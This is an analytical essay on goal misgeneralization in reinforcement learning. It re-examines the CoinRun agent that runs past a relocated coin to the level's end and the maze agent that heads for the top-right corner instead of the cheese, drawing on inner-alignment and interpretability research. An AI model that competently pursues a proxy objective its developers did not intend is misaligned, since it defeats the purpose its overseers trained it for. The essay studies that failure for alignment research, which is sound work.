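# Did the Agent Learn the Wrong Goal or Follow a Correlated Feature? Goal Misgeneralization Cases Re-examined

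## Two descriptions of the same failure

CoinRun is a simple platform game in which the player starts at the left of a level, gets past saws, enemies and chasms, and collects a coin at the far right. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained an agent to play it, rewarding it only for collecting the coin. When they then moved the coin to random places, the agent still handled the obstacles well but mostly ran past the coin to the end of the level.

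The usual description, the goal account, is that the agent learned the wrong goal and pursues it competently. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), for example, describes the CoinRun agent as having learned to go to the end of the level instead of learning to collect the coin. A plainer description, the correlation account, is that the agent's actions came to depend on a feature that was correlated with reward in training. A feature is any property of the input, such as colour, shape or position, that a network can detect and respond to. The wall at the end of a CoinRun level would be such a feature, since the coin always stood next to it during training.

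Both descriptions fit what the agent did. Does the first predict anything that the second does not?

The choice of description affects how we should expect the agent to behave. If it has a goal, we should expect it to reach that goal by routes it never took in training, and perhaps to turn back if it overshoots. Langosco and colleagues argue that a capable agent with a wrong goal may be more dangerous than an incompetent one, because it can use its skills to reach arbitrarily bad situations. That argument relies on the goal account. If we know only that certain pixels make certain actions more likely, we have no particular reason to expect the agent to keep using its skills toward the same end when the pixels change.

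### How the agents learn

In reinforcement learning, an agent observes its environment at each step, takes an action and receives a number called the reward. Training changes the agent so that it collects more total reward. In CoinRun, the agent gets a reward of 10 for collecting the coin and 0 for everything else. The agent chooses its actions using a policy, which here is a neural network that turns observations into probabilities over actions.

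Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, set out the training method behind these agents, known as PPO. In the usual set-up it trains two things at once. The actor is the policy. The critic estimates the value of the present situation, that is, how much reward the agent can expect to collect from there on. Training goes in rounds. The current policy plays for a while, and the program then works out for each action an advantage $\hat A_t$, roughly how much better things went than the critic had estimated. Actions with a positive advantage become more likely, actions with a negative one less likely. Very large updates can ruin a policy, so PPO limits what one round can change. If $r_t$ is the new probability of an action divided by its old probability, the program maximizes the average over the batch of

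$$\min\big(r_t\hat A_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(r_t,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,\hat A_t\big),$$

where "clip" holds $r_t$ between the two bounds. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, the setting that did best in their tests, raising the probability of a good action by more than a fifth gains nothing further.

The critic learns alongside the actor, from the squared error of its value estimates. In the agents discussed here, both sit on top of one shared network. In *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures*, the first announcement of the coin experiment, jbkjr and Langosco (2021) warn against treating the two as one, because the agent does not use the value estimate when it picks an action. The actor and critic can therefore respond to different things.

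In the CoinRun training levels, the coin is always at the right-hand end, so this procedure cannot distinguish reaching the coin from reaching the end. Any run that does one also does the other, with the same reward, advantages and updates. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) points out that once training is over, an agent's actions no longer depend on the objective that shaped it. The trained agent is a fixed function from pixels to action probabilities, and both accounts describe that function.

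The function is a convolutional network. A convolutional layer slides a set of small filters across the image, and each filter produces a grid of numbers showing how strongly the image matched it at each position. Each number is an activation, and the whole grid from one filter is a channel. A filter that detects yellow does so wherever yellow appears, and its channel records where. Later layers do the same to the grids of earlier ones. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examines another of the Langosco agents, a maze solver with 15 convolutional layers and 3.5 million parameters. About halfway through, the network has 128 channels of 16 × 16, or 32,768 activations per maze image. Researchers can remove or zero some of these activations to see how the agent's behaviour changes, which is called an ablation. They can also overwrite,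 add to or swap activations while the network runs, without retraining it, which is called an activation intervention. These experiments give evidence about the function that watching the agent play does not.

The games come from Procgen, a set of 16 introduced in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) to test whether agents learn a skill or memorize particular levels. A program generates each level with a new layout, new artwork and new positions for many of the objects. The agent sees a 64 × 64 colour image and chooses among 15 actions. Cobbe and colleagues found that agents overfit badly to small sets of levels and needed as many as 10,000 levels before they did about as well on new levels as on the ones they had trained on. Agents trained on one fixed sequence of levels seemed to make progress, but did very poorly once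 the levels came in random order.

A memorized sequence of moves can't explain the coin result, because Langosco and colleagues trained on 100,000 levels, far too many for memorization to work. But Procgen doesn't vary everything. The CoinRun generator varies the platforms, crates and obstacles but always puts the coin at the far right. In Maze, where a mouse looks for a piece of cheese, the original game places the cheese at random, so Langosco and colleagues had to fix it in the top-right corner to create a similar gap. An agent can therefore train on 100,000 different levels and never see one that separates the coin from the end of the level.

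### Goal misgeneralization and failures of capability

Goal misgeneralization occurs when an agent stays competent in a new environment but acts as if it were pursuing something other than what earned it reward in training. The new environment must be out of distribution, meaning that it differs systematically from the training environments. A fresh CoinRun level with the coin in its usual place does not count. Langosco and colleagues use "intended objective" for what the agent was rewarded for in training and "behavioural objective" for what it appears to pursue in the new environment.

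The two can separate only if there is a proxy, something that coincides with the intended objective in training but differs from it in the test environment. The match in training can be imperfect. According to *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), situations where the proxy and the true goal differ need only be rare in training, because a policy that pursues the proxy then scores almost as well as the best possible policy.

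Agents also fail by acting incoherently, with no apparent behavioural objective, which is called a capability failure. In the slides for their conference talk, Langosco and colleagues give the example of a CoinRun agent that sees the game with its contrast altered. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) flipped an agent's view of a three-dimensional world upside down, and the agent got stuck in one place and did nothing coherent.

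The two kinds of failure are harder to separate than the examples suggest. The CoinRun agent arguably lacks a capability too, the ability to find a coin wherever it is. Shah and colleagues try to address this by requiring that the agent still be able to do the intended task in the new setting, meaning that a little extra training or prompting would bring the ability out. If it cannot, they count the case as a failure of capability. Langosco and colleagues have no such condition. They require low reward and behaviour that looks goal-directed by a formal test. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) classes their definition as semi-formal because it does not specify how low the reward must be.

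Shah and colleagues use "goal" in an "as if" sense. Their definition explicitly requires no internal representation of a goal and no desire to pursue one; it is enough that one can view the behaviour as performing some task well. A defender of the correlation account can accept that definition, agree that the CoinRun agent satisfies it, and still doubt that the word "goal" adds any information.

The history of the label explains some of the confusion. In their 2021 announcement, jbkjr and Langosco used the term "objective robustness failures", and the 2022 paper took the present name from Shah and colleagues. Langosco and jbkjr offered the cases as evidence about inner alignment, the problem of making the objective a trained model optimizes match the objective used to train it. The term "inner alignment" comes from Hubinger and colleagues, who had imagined a case very like the later experiments: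 an agent is rewarded for reaching doors in mazes where every door is red, then has to act in a maze with blue doors and red things that are not doors. It might go to the doors or to whatever is red.

For Hubinger and colleagues, though, inner alignment concerns models that search through outputs or plans and score them against an objective represented inside the model. Langosco and colleagues state that their work does not demonstrate that their agents do this. A strong theory about goals inside networks inspired the experiments, but they directly support only a claim about behaviour.

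### Shortcuts and underspecification

Researchers in supervised learning, where a network learns to label examples correctly, know this kind of failure well and explain it without mentioning goals. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines a shortcut as a decision rule that works on test data of the same kind as the training data but fails on data that differ systematically. For example, a network that labels photographs of cows correctly may be relying on the grass and so miss a cow on a beach.

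"Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks" gives a toy example in which a small network was trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, the moons were always at the top left or bottom right, and the moons were smaller. At least three rules therefore gave perfect answers: go by shape, count the white pixels, or go by location. Shape was the intended rule, but the training pictures did not distinguish it from the other two. The network went by location, and it did no better than guessing when the shapes were moved.

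When several rules fit the training data, which one the learner adopts depends on its inductive bias, the set of assumptions that make some solutions easier to learn than others. Geirhos and colleagues trace this bias to the architecture, the training data, the loss function and the optimizer. The effects of these factors are hard to predict. For example, Geirhos and colleagues say that a convolutional network could not have used the location shortcut with the stars and moons. Yet the maze agent is convolutional and still often heads for a corner, probably because the layers above the convolutions can treat one part of the grid differently from another.

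*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls the general condition underspecification, meaning that a training procedure could return many different predictors that do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. The paper distinguishes this from a second problem, in which the misleading feature improves the score. For instance, doctors had drawn ink marks around suspicious skin lesions, and a network trained on the photographs did better by using the marks. In that second case, one expects every network trained the same way to show the same defect. Underspecified procedures can produce networks that match in training but differ in use, even when only the random seed changed, which is the number that fixes the chance elements of training.

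CoinRun belongs on the underspecified side, because an agent that went for the coin would have earned just as much reward in training. Yet chance seems to have had little effect on the outcome, since Langosco and colleagues report the same behaviour across several seeds. Inductive bias apparently led to the same outcome each time. The researchers suggest that agents will tend to learn proxies that rest on simpler features than the intended objective, or that offer more frequent signs of progress.

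Langosco and colleagues were aware of these criticisms. They note that goal misgeneralization resembles the use of unreliable features in supervised learning, cite the work on both shortcuts and underspecification, and say that the mapping from situations to reward is underspecified in their coin and maze games. They claim that reinforcement learning allows a cleaner separation between an agent's capabilities (roughly, its grasp of how the environment works) and its goal (roughly, its grasp of the reward), which are hard to separate in an image classifier. The claim is plausible for an agent that jumps over saws on its way to the wrong place. But it assumes that "goal" refers to something definite in the trained agent, and the correlation account questions that assumption.

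### How to compare the two accounts

Either account can fit any behavior if its defender fills in the details afterwards. Hubinger and colleagues illustrate this for goals with a bottle cap, which one can always describe as having the objective of behaving like a bottle cap. It achieves that objective perfectly, but the description is uninformative. The correlation account has the same weakness. Any policy that responds to its input responds to some feature of it, and after the fact there will usually be one that was correlated with reward.

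The fair way to compare the two descriptions is to use each to predict the agent's behaviour in a new test before running it. A description is worth having if it gives more accurate predictions than the other, or equally accurate ones with less information. Information here means what one must write down to make the prediction: which features matter, how much each counts, and what exceptions apply.

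Suppose the agent in the maze with red doors turns out to go to red things, and a red ball is placed behind a wall so that the agent must first walk away from the ball to reach it. The short description "its goal is to reach red things" implies that the agent will take the detour. "Its actions depend on redness" implies only that painting the ball blue would change something about the agent's behavior. A defender of the second description could make it more specific: "it steps towards red whenever red is in view". This implies that the agent will end up pressed against the wall. If the agent takes the detour, the goal account is correct in this test. If it gets stuck, the more specific correlation account is correct, and describing the agent as having a goal was misleading.

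This standard is more neutral than the one Geirhos and colleagues recommend. They adapt Morgan's Canon, a maxim from animal psychology, into a rule for machine learning that researchers should never credit a network with a high-level ability when a shortcut adequately explains the result. The rule is a useful check on people who see human strategies everywhere, but it puts the burden of proof on the goal account and assumes that the feature description is simpler. That is sometimes true, but a full list of an agent's responses to every arrangement of walls and cheese is much longer than "it goes to the cheese". Mini and colleagues, by contrast, argue for studying goals in the hope that knowing a system's goals makes its behaviour in new contexts easier to predict. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) show a way to check this.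 They fit one score per object, then test whether the scores predict an agent's choices between pairs of objects left out of the fitting.

For agents that move around, the comparison is often between a directional bias and a navigational target. An agent with a directional bias tends to choose a certain action, such as "right", wherever it is. An agent with a navigational target heads for a place or object, so its direction changes when someone moves the target or the agent. On an ordinary CoinRun level, the player starts at the left and the level ends at the right, so both patterns produce the same run.

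## CoinRun: a tendency to move right or a place to reach

Langosco and colleagues trained a CoinRun agent for 200 million steps with the coin at the far right, then tested it on newly generated levels with the coin in a random reachable place. The agent sometimes ran into the coin by accident, but often missed it and continued to the end of the level. Shah and colleagues built their own version of CoinRun with a movable coin and posted videos of an agent that also goes to the end of the level, though they describe the videos as cherry-picked.

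In *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the first version of the Langosco paper, Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021) give two accounts of what the agent learned, if not to get the coin. When they describe the experiment, they write that it learned to reach the far right end of the level, which is a navigational target. When they classify the cases, they write that it learned to move right, which is a directional bias.

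### Four hypotheses

At least four descriptions fit the training runs. The agent might head for the coin, for the place where the level ends, or for the wall there. Or it might tend to press right and deal with saws and chasms as they come up. These descriptions predict different behaviour once someone changes the level.

| What guides the agent | Coin moved | Coin moved and end wall made permeable | Level mirrored, so that the agent starts at the right and the level ends at the left |
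|---|---|---|---|
| The coin | Goes to the coin, turning back if it has passed it | Goes to the coin | Goes to the coin |
| The end of the level | Runs to the end | Stops about where the level ends | Runs left |
| The wall | Runs to the wall | Stops at the wall | Runs left |
| A tendency to press right | Runs right until something blocks it | Goes through the wall | Stays against the right-hand edge |

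Moving the coin tests only the coin hypothesis, because the other three hypotheses predict the same behavior. The forum post *Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization* notes in a footnote that "always travel to the right" and "go to the end of the level" would produce different behavior if the agent started somewhere other than the left edge, or if the level ended somewhere other than the right edge. The mirrored level makes both changes, but it also changes almost everything else in the picture, and an agent that played badly in it would give us no evidence about its target. A permeable wall alters the picture less, since it can look like an ordinary wall until the agent touches it.

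### How often the agent gets the coin anyway

Some cases of an agent running past the coin are weaker evidence against the coin hypothesis than they seem. In *Understanding RL Vision*, Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) studied another agent trained on CoinRun and noted that the agent always appears in the centre of the picture and that coins never appear in the left half. The coin was therefore always ahead during training, so an agent that has passed the coin sees a kind of picture that training never included, and it may fail to turn back for that reason. Missing a coin that is ahead but slightly off the route is better evidence against the hypothesis.

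An agent that ignores coins can still collect many of them, so we also need a baseline for comparison. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, repeated the training and tested their agent on 50,000 levels with randomly placed coins. It collected the coin in 59.13% of them. A baseline that cycles at random among moving right, right and up, and right and down collected it in 55.50%.

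With 50,000 levels, the standard error on the agent's score is only about 0.2 percentage points, so the gap of 3.63 points is unlikely to be chance. But the gap is hard to interpret, because the number of coins an agent collects depends on how far it gets before it dies or gets stuck, and on how often it touches a coin in passing. The trained agent has learned to avoid monsters and lava, and Armstrong and colleagues think this could plausibly explain the whole gap. One might even have expected better survival to produce a larger gap. Perhaps the trained agent jumps over some coins that a clumsier one would bump into, but we can't tell from the two percentages.

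For comparison, Armstrong and colleagues trained an agent that does seek the coin. They used a proprietary method called ACE, which constructs two candidate reward functions from pictures of the new levels and lets a person choose between them. The agent goes back for a coin it has passed, yet it collected the coin in only 71.70% of levels. On this measure, coin-seeking scores about 16 percentage points higher than undirected rightward movement, and the standard agent closes less than a quarter of that gap.

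Individual levels are more informative than the averages. In one level, the standard agent jumps up and down at the right-hand wall indefinitely while the coin is visible behind it. In another, it stays on the left, short of some monsters, and never goes for the coin near them. The ACE agent jumps straight to that coin and gets the reward before the monsters come close.

Langosco and colleagues used a different baseline, in which the coin is invisible. This is a better control because an agent that can't see the coin keeps all its skill at surviving, so if it misses the coin more often, the difference must come from not seeing it. The agent that can see the coin does miss it somewhat less often than this baseline, though the paper shows the difference only in a graph. These results aren't directly comparable with Armstrong's percentages. Armstrong and colleagues remark that their scores look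 quite different, and that one of the earlier paper's authors confirmed to them that the baselines were different. The scoring also differs, since Koch and colleagues counted a failure of objective only when the agent missed the coin and reached the end, and put deaths and stuck agents in a separate category.

The coin therefore seems to have a small effect on the agent's behavior. Saying that the agent's goal is to reach the end of the level leaves out that effect. The correlation account allows for it, since the coin was as well correlated with reward as anything in the game, but gave no reason to expect such a small effect.

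### The permeable wall

To test whether the agent was heading for the wall at the end of the level, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. The agent went through it in 114 of 114 cases. If we treat the cases as independent, this means that the agent would stop at the wall less than about 3% of the time. The hypothesis that the agent learned to move right predicts this result, whereas the hypothesis that it learned to reach the wall, on its most natural reading, predicts that it would stop there.

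The end-of-level hypothesis is harder to rule out because "the end" is ambiguous. If it means the place where levels normally end, the agent reached it and kept going. But it could also mean the farthest point to the right that the agent can reach. In that case, making the wall permeable moved the end, and an agent with that goal should go through the wall. This reading fits the result, but anyone who adopts it only after seeing the result can't count it as a successful prediction.

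The permeable wall experiment shows that the agent doesn't treat the wall as a stopping place. This is strong evidence for a directional bias, but the wall could still influence how the agent approaches it. Collecting the coin ended the level in training, so the agent never learned what to do after arriving. It could therefore steer by the wall without any tendency to stay there. A more sensitive experiment would hide the wall while the agent is still some distance away and measure whether its action probabilities change.

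### The critic responds to the wall

The evidence from the critic, the other half of the network, is different. Langosco and colleagues examined its value estimates over 950 images and found that the estimates rose at the end of the level whether or not a coin was visible. The critic had apparently learned to use the end of the level as a sign that reward was near.

A toy example from Hilton and colleagues shows why training permits this. Suppose the value estimate ought to rise by 2 percentage points when the end of the level comes into view. Write $c$ for whether a coin is visible and $w$ for whether a long wall is, each 1 or 0, and let the critic add

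$$a\,c + b\,w$$

to its estimate. Since coin and wall appear together in training, only the sum $a+b=2$ matters. A critic with $a=1$ and $b=1$ does as well as one with $a=3$ and $b=-1$, and so does one with $a=0$ and $b=2$. The weights come apart only when someone separates the objects: a coin alone then raises the estimate by $a$, and a wall alone raises it by $b$. The result on the 950 images implies that $b$ is well above zero. It doesn't imply that $a$ is zero.

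Langosco and colleagues also made attribution maps, using the gradient of the value estimate with respect to the pixels to show how much the estimate would change if a pixel changed slightly. In both training and test levels the end wall stood out, and occasionally the coin, enemies and saws did too. The researchers concluded only that the wall appears to matter more than the coin, which might still matter somewhat. They ignored whether each influence was positive or negative because the signs were hard to interpret. Hilton and colleagues also found the signs hard to interpret and suspected that correlated features were the cause. In the toy example, a critic with $b=-1$ would still predict reward correctly even though the wall lowers its value estimate.

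The critic responds to the wall, while the actor goes straight through it. This is what Langosco and colleagues mean when they say that the two learned different proxies. Their different jobs help explain this. The critic has to predict reward, which depends on how far away the coin is. Training multiplies future reward by 0.999 for every step of delay, so a coin 100 steps away is worth about 9.05 instead of 10, even if the agent is certain to reach it. The risk of dying on the way lowers the estimate further. Seeing a wall therefore helps the critic predict reward. The actor only has to pick the next action, and on an ordinary stretch of level the best action is the same whether the end is 20 steps away or 200.

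*Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcin, McInroe et al., 2025) provides broader evidence for this division of labour. It compares PPO agents trained on Procgen with separate actor and critic networks to agents that use a shared network. Relative to the shared network, the separate actor encoded 23% more information about which action the agent had taken between two consecutive frames, but 96% less about which frames follow one another and less about which level the agent was in. The separate critic encoded 48% less information about the action, more than four times as much about which frames follow one another, and more about the level. The Langosco agents share most of their network, so these measurements don't apply to them directly. But their actor and critic have separate output layers, and the actor's layer need not use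 what the shared layers encode about the wall.

The split makes it hard to say that "the agent learned goal G". The critic's estimates suggest that G is reaching the wall, while the actor's behaviour suggests that G is moving right. The actor's behaviour should decide the matter, because only the actor picks the actions. In their 2021 forum announcement, the researchers had suggested that the actor and critic both favoured the proxy over the coin, but the test with the permeable wall shows that there were two proxies, one for each.

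### Features inside a CoinRun network

Hilton and colleagues studied the internals of a CoinRun agent before anyone had tested moving the coin. They trained a fairly small convolutional network for about 2 billion steps and focused on the third of its five convolutional layers, whose features were easiest to interpret. They collected a few thousand frames from play and applied non-negative matrix factorization, which breaks a large table of numbers into a few parts that roughly add up to the original. Each part was a weighted combination of channels. They labelled 16 of these parts by looking at the image patches that most activated each one.

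One of the 16 features responded to coins and another to long left-facing walls, so this network could detect both of the objects that mark the end of a level. Others responded to saws, steps, enemies and the ends of platforms. However, the labels don't fully describe what the features respond to. The feature labelled "coin" also responded to a white square in the top left of the screen, which in the original version of the game indicates that the player is moving right at full speed. At one point the value estimate jumped from 95% to 98% for a single frame because the network misidentified a curved yellow-brown background shape next to a wall as a coin.

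To check that such features affect behaviour, Hilton and colleagues edited the network's weights to make the agent blind to a particular hazard. If $v$ is the direction that represents saws and $x$ is the list of activations at one position in the picture, the edited network passes on

$$x - \frac{v\cdot x}{\lVert v\rVert^2}\,v,$$

which is $x$ with the part along $v$ removed. They tested each version on 10,000 levels and recorded what caused the failures.

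| Percentage of levels failed because of | Saw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Several or other causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Blinded to saws | 12.76 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Blinded to enemies moving left | 0.36 | 4.69 | 0.97 | 0.07 |

The edits were well targeted but incomplete. When the researchers made the saws themselves invisible, the original network failed 32.20% of levels because of them, far more than the edited network did with visible saws. The network must therefore have other ways to detect saws.

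These results support the idea that the agent combines a tendency to go right with several fairly independent ways of avoiding hazards, since one of these can be damaged without much effect on the rest. They don't show what makes the agent go right, because Hilton and colleagues edited only the responses to saws and enemies. A similar experiment could test this by blinding the agent to coins and to long walls. If the actor has a directional bias, it should play the ordinary levels about as well as before, even if the critic's estimates become very inaccurate.

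The researchers who moved the coin then tested this published network on their modified levels, where it ran past the coin as their own agent had. When they applied Hilton's tools to it on those levels, the coin generally no longer contributed positively to the value estimate, and no single feature picked out coins wherever they were. Several features responded to coins, but also to saws or coloured ground. This would make sense if the network had learned to detect a coin partly by its surroundings, which had always been the same in training.

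Hilton replied on the forum that the agent was clearly "trying to get to the end of the level, not the coin", but had reservations about the analysis of its features. The network had trained on the original CoinRun, while the modified levels came from the Procgen version, which lacks the squares that show the player's speed. The images therefore differed more from the training images than the researchers had realized. The researchers had also used the modified levels both to choose which features to examine and to measure how much those features mattered, so a coin feature with a weakened effect might not have been selected. Even if the coin did lose its effect on the value estimate, this could be because the early layers respond less to a coin in an unusual place or because the later layers give that response less weight. Hilton's remark came before the permeable-wall result. It compares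 the end of the level only with the coin and doesn't address the possibility that the agent wasn't trying to reach any particular place.

Later studies of CoinRun networks have not settled whether the agent learned to move right or to reach a place. *Interpretable Learning Dynamics in Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (Pandev, 2025) mapped which parts of the picture five kinds of agent respond to as they train. However, it used only 10 levels and a million steps, and did not move the coin. In Hilton's experiments, agents trained on 100 levels completed fewer than two-thirds of new ones, and their features were mostly uninterpretable, so maps from 10 levels may largely reflect memorization. *RolloutFaith* (2026) includes CoinRun among its tests, but it intervenes on models that predict how the game will look, not on agents that play it.

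### Is moving right a goal?

Koch and colleagues called the CoinRun behaviour an "action space proxy", meaning that the agent followed a simple rule about its own actions, "move right", instead of the reward, which it could have identified from a simple input feature, the yellow coin. The forum announcement has nearly the same sentence with an added "not", which implies that no simple input feature would have identified the reward. Their paper's version makes more sense because the coin is visually distinctive. The 2022 paper calls the behaviour a "directional proxy" instead.

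The older term draws attention to a problem for the correlation account. That account is about features, which are properties of the input, but moving right is a property of the output. If the agent tends to press right whatever is on the screen, the tendency doesn't depend on any feature, and the action itself was correlated with reward. If rightward actions have positive advantages in most situations, PPO can produce this tendency by raising a constant in the actor's last layer, which makes those actions more likely everywhere. The correlation account describes the critic and its wall very well, but to cover the actor it has to include actions that were correlated with reward as well as features.

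The agent also does more than press right. It times its jumps, and Armstrong's agent held back from monsters. A more accurate description would be "it moves right unless a hazard requires another action", which leaves open whether the agent has a goal.

The CoinRun agent has a goal by Koch and colleagues' own standard. They follow the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", on which a system has a goal if describing it as pursuing one helps predict its behaviour. "It is trying to get as far right as it can" predicts most of what the agent does on levels it has never seen. But "it moves right and avoids hazards" is equally short and predicts the same behaviour there.

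The two descriptions differ in situations where moving right is a poor way to get far to the right. A stream flows around boulders and reaches the sea from many starting points, so we can often predict its course by supposing that it is trying to reach the sea. But it also collects in hollows along the way, because water never runs uphill in order to get lower later. The equivalent in CoinRun would be a pocket closed on the right, with an exit on the left that leads up and over. An agent that is trying to get as far right as possible should back out and go around, while an agent with a directional bias should stay in the pocket, pressing against the wall. Armstrong's agent, jumping at the end of the level, looks like it has a directional bias, but both descriptions predict what it did, because there was nowhere farther right for it to go.

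Even an agent with a real target might fail this test, because these agents have no memory and choose each action from the current frame alone. Hilton and colleagues trace many of their agent's rare failures to this limitation. An agent that had backed out of the pocket could lose sight of the obstacle, turn right and walk back in. A maze avoids this problem because the agent sees the whole layout at every step. The route to the top-right corner of a maze also often begins by going left or down.

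## The maze agent: when it goes to the cheese and when to the corner

Procgen mazes have no loops, so only one direct route joins any two squares. The maze agent reached the cheese in almost every training episode, but when the cheese is away from the top-right corner, the agent often heads towards that corner instead. It clearly takes the walls into account, which makes a navigational target more plausible here than in CoinRun, though it is harder to say what that target is.

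### Fifteen networks

Langosco and colleagues trained 15 maze networks that differ in where the cheese could appear. For network $n$, with $n$ from 1 to 15, the program put the cheese on a random free square among the top-right $n \times n$ squares. The mazes ranged from 3 × 3 to 25 × 25 squares, and the agent always started at the bottom left. The cheese is always in the top-right corner when $n=1$, but it can be almost anywhere when $n=15$ because the region then covers the whole of many mazes.

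Mini and colleagues chose to study the $n=5$ network because it misgeneralizes, it is large enough to be hard to understand, and people can easily see what trade-offs an agent is making in a maze. It was the first network they looked at, and they didn't compare all 15 before choosing. It turned out to be useful because it sometimes goes for the cheese and sometimes doesn't, whereas networks 1 and 2 never went after cheese outside the top-right 5 × 5 squares.

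In testing, the cheese can be anywhere. In many test mazes it lies on the way to the top-right corner, so we can't tell which of the two the agent is heading for. The informative mazes have a decision square, where the paths to the cheese and the corner diverge. Mini and colleagues drew 10,000 random mazes, ran the agent once in each, and discarded those that had no decision square or had the cheese inside the 5 × 5 region. In the remaining 5,239 mazes, the agent reached the cheese 71.4% of the time.

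Assuming that the agent's goal is the cheese therefore gives a wrong prediction in 28.6% of these mazes, and assuming that it is the corner gives one in at least 71.4%. When the agent misses the cheese, it sometimes settles well short of the corner, and *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy* mentions rare runs in which this network gets stuck in an unexpected part of the maze. Mini's team had expected to find a cheese goal and a corner goal, and at first they dismissed such runs as exceptions.

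### Predicting which way it goes

If the choice depends on the layout, it should be predictable from the layout. Mini and colleagues tried to predict it from 11 measurements of each maze. Ten were distances between five pairs of landmarks, with each pair measured both in a straight line and in steps along the path. The pairs were the cheese and the decision square, and each of these with the top-right square and with the top-right 5 × 5 region. The eleventh was the straight-line distance from the cheese to the bottom-left corner of the game grid.

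They then used logistic regression, which estimates the probability $p$ that the agent reaches the cheese from measurements $x_1,\dots,x_k$:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = b_0 + b_1x_1 + \dots + b_kx_k.$$

A negative coefficient $b_i$ means the agent is less likely to reach the cheese when that distance is longer. They fitted the formula with a penalty on large coefficients, which tends to set the coefficients of unhelpful measurements to exactly zero. They used 80% of the mazes for fitting and the other 20% for testing.

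Always guessing "cheese" is right 71.4% of the time. Six of the measurements, each used alone, were more accurate, at 73.2% to 77.5%, and all six had negative coefficients. The distances from the decision square to the corner did slightly worse than always guessing "cheese".

Each of the six successful distances can be largely predicted from the others, which makes their coefficients hard to interpret. As with the coin and the wall in the CoinRun toy example, raising one coefficient and lowering another can leave the formula's predictions almost unchanged. A standard check is the variance inflation factor, $1/(1-R^2)$, where $R^2$ is the share of the variation in one measurement that the others account for. Mini and colleagues treat a value above 4 as a warning. The six distances had values between 5.16 and 107.96, and the highest means that the other five distances account for about 99%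 of the variation in that one.

The researchers therefore looked for coefficients whose signs stayed the same. They fitted all six distances together on 2,000 random splits of the data, with an average accuracy of 84.1%, and found three distances whose coefficients stayed negative. A formula using only those three distances was right 82.4% of the time.

| Distance | Accuracy using it alone | Coefficient with all three | Accuracy using only the other two |
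|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese to top-right square, straight line | 77.3% | −1.405 | 75.9% |
| Decision square to cheese, steps | 75.4% | −0.577 | 81.9% |
| Decision square to cheese, straight line | 76.1% | −0.516 | 81.7% |

(The researchers must have put the distances on a common scale first. With distances counted in squares, these coefficients would give the agent almost no chance of reaching any cheese.)

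The agent is more likely to go for cheese that is near the corner and near the point where it has to choose. A formula that uses three distances makes more than a third fewer errors than always predicting that the agent will go to the cheese. No formula of this kind could be right every time, because the agent picks its actions at random according to its probabilities and the researchers ran it only once per maze.

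The other networks give similar results for two of the three distances. Mini and colleagues fitted the same formula to networks 3 to 15, using about 550 mazes for each. The coefficients for steps to the cheese and for the cheese's distance from the corner were negative in all 13 networks. The coefficient for straight-line distance to the cheese was negative in nine, zero in three and positive in one.

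### Why straight-line distance matters

The weakest of the three effects has attracted the most interest, because it bears on whether the agent is pursuing fixed goals. Suppose that it values the cheese at $V_c$ and the corner at $V_k$, and discounts each by a factor $\gamma<1$ for every step it must take to get there. If the cheese is $d_c$ steps away and the corner $d_k$ steps away, it should go for the cheese when

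$$\gamma^{d_c}V_c > \gamma^{d_k}V_k,\quad\text{that is, when}\quad d_c-d_k < \frac{\ln(V_c/V_k)}{\ln(1/\gamma)}.$$

The right-hand side is a constant, so only the step counts matter. Cheese just behind a wall and cheese at the far end of a long corridor should be equally attractive if they are the same number of steps away. If the agent prefers the cheese behind the wall, no choice of $V_c$, $V_k$ and $\gamma$ can explain its behaviour.

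Peli Grietzer and Alex Turner, two members of Mini's team, make this argument in *Behavioral Statistics for a Maze-Solving Agent* (2023), but they call their evidence for the effect weak. Dropping straight-line distance to the cheese as a predictor lowered accuracy by 0.7 percentage points, or about 37 mazes in 5,239, and did not lower it at all in a second batch of 10,000 runs. They also edited mazes by hand. When they lengthened the path to the cheese but kept the straight-line distances the same, the agent reliably became less likely to turn towards it. Edits that changed the straight-line distance were harder to make and gave mixed results. Turner later regretted making the effect a headline result. By contrast, Mini and colleagues conclude in their main text that visual closeness to the cheese activates the agent's pursuit of it, and express caution only in an appendix.

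The straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner is a bigger problem for a simple utility function with two fixed targets. Once the step counts are known, this distance should be irrelevant too, yet it is the best predictor of the three, and dropping it makes the predictions 6.5 points worse. Its coefficient stays large and negative even when Grietzer and Turner add the number of steps from the cheese to the corner as a predictor. The case against fixed values therefore doesn't depend on the doubtful effect.

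That added step count, however, gives some support to the idea of discounting. It raises accuracy from 82.4% to 84.1%, a bigger gain than straight-line distance to the cheese gives. Its coefficient is positive here but negative when the step count is used alone, and Grietzer and Turner decline to interpret it because of this change of sign. But in a maze without loops, the path from the cheese to the corner passes through the decision square, so its length is exactly $d_c+d_k$. With $d_c$ fixed, the positive coefficient therefore means that the agent is more likely to take the cheese when the corner is farther from the decision square, as a discounting agent would be. Perhaps the agent does something like discounting, but with a value for the cheese that falls as the cheese gets farther from the corner.

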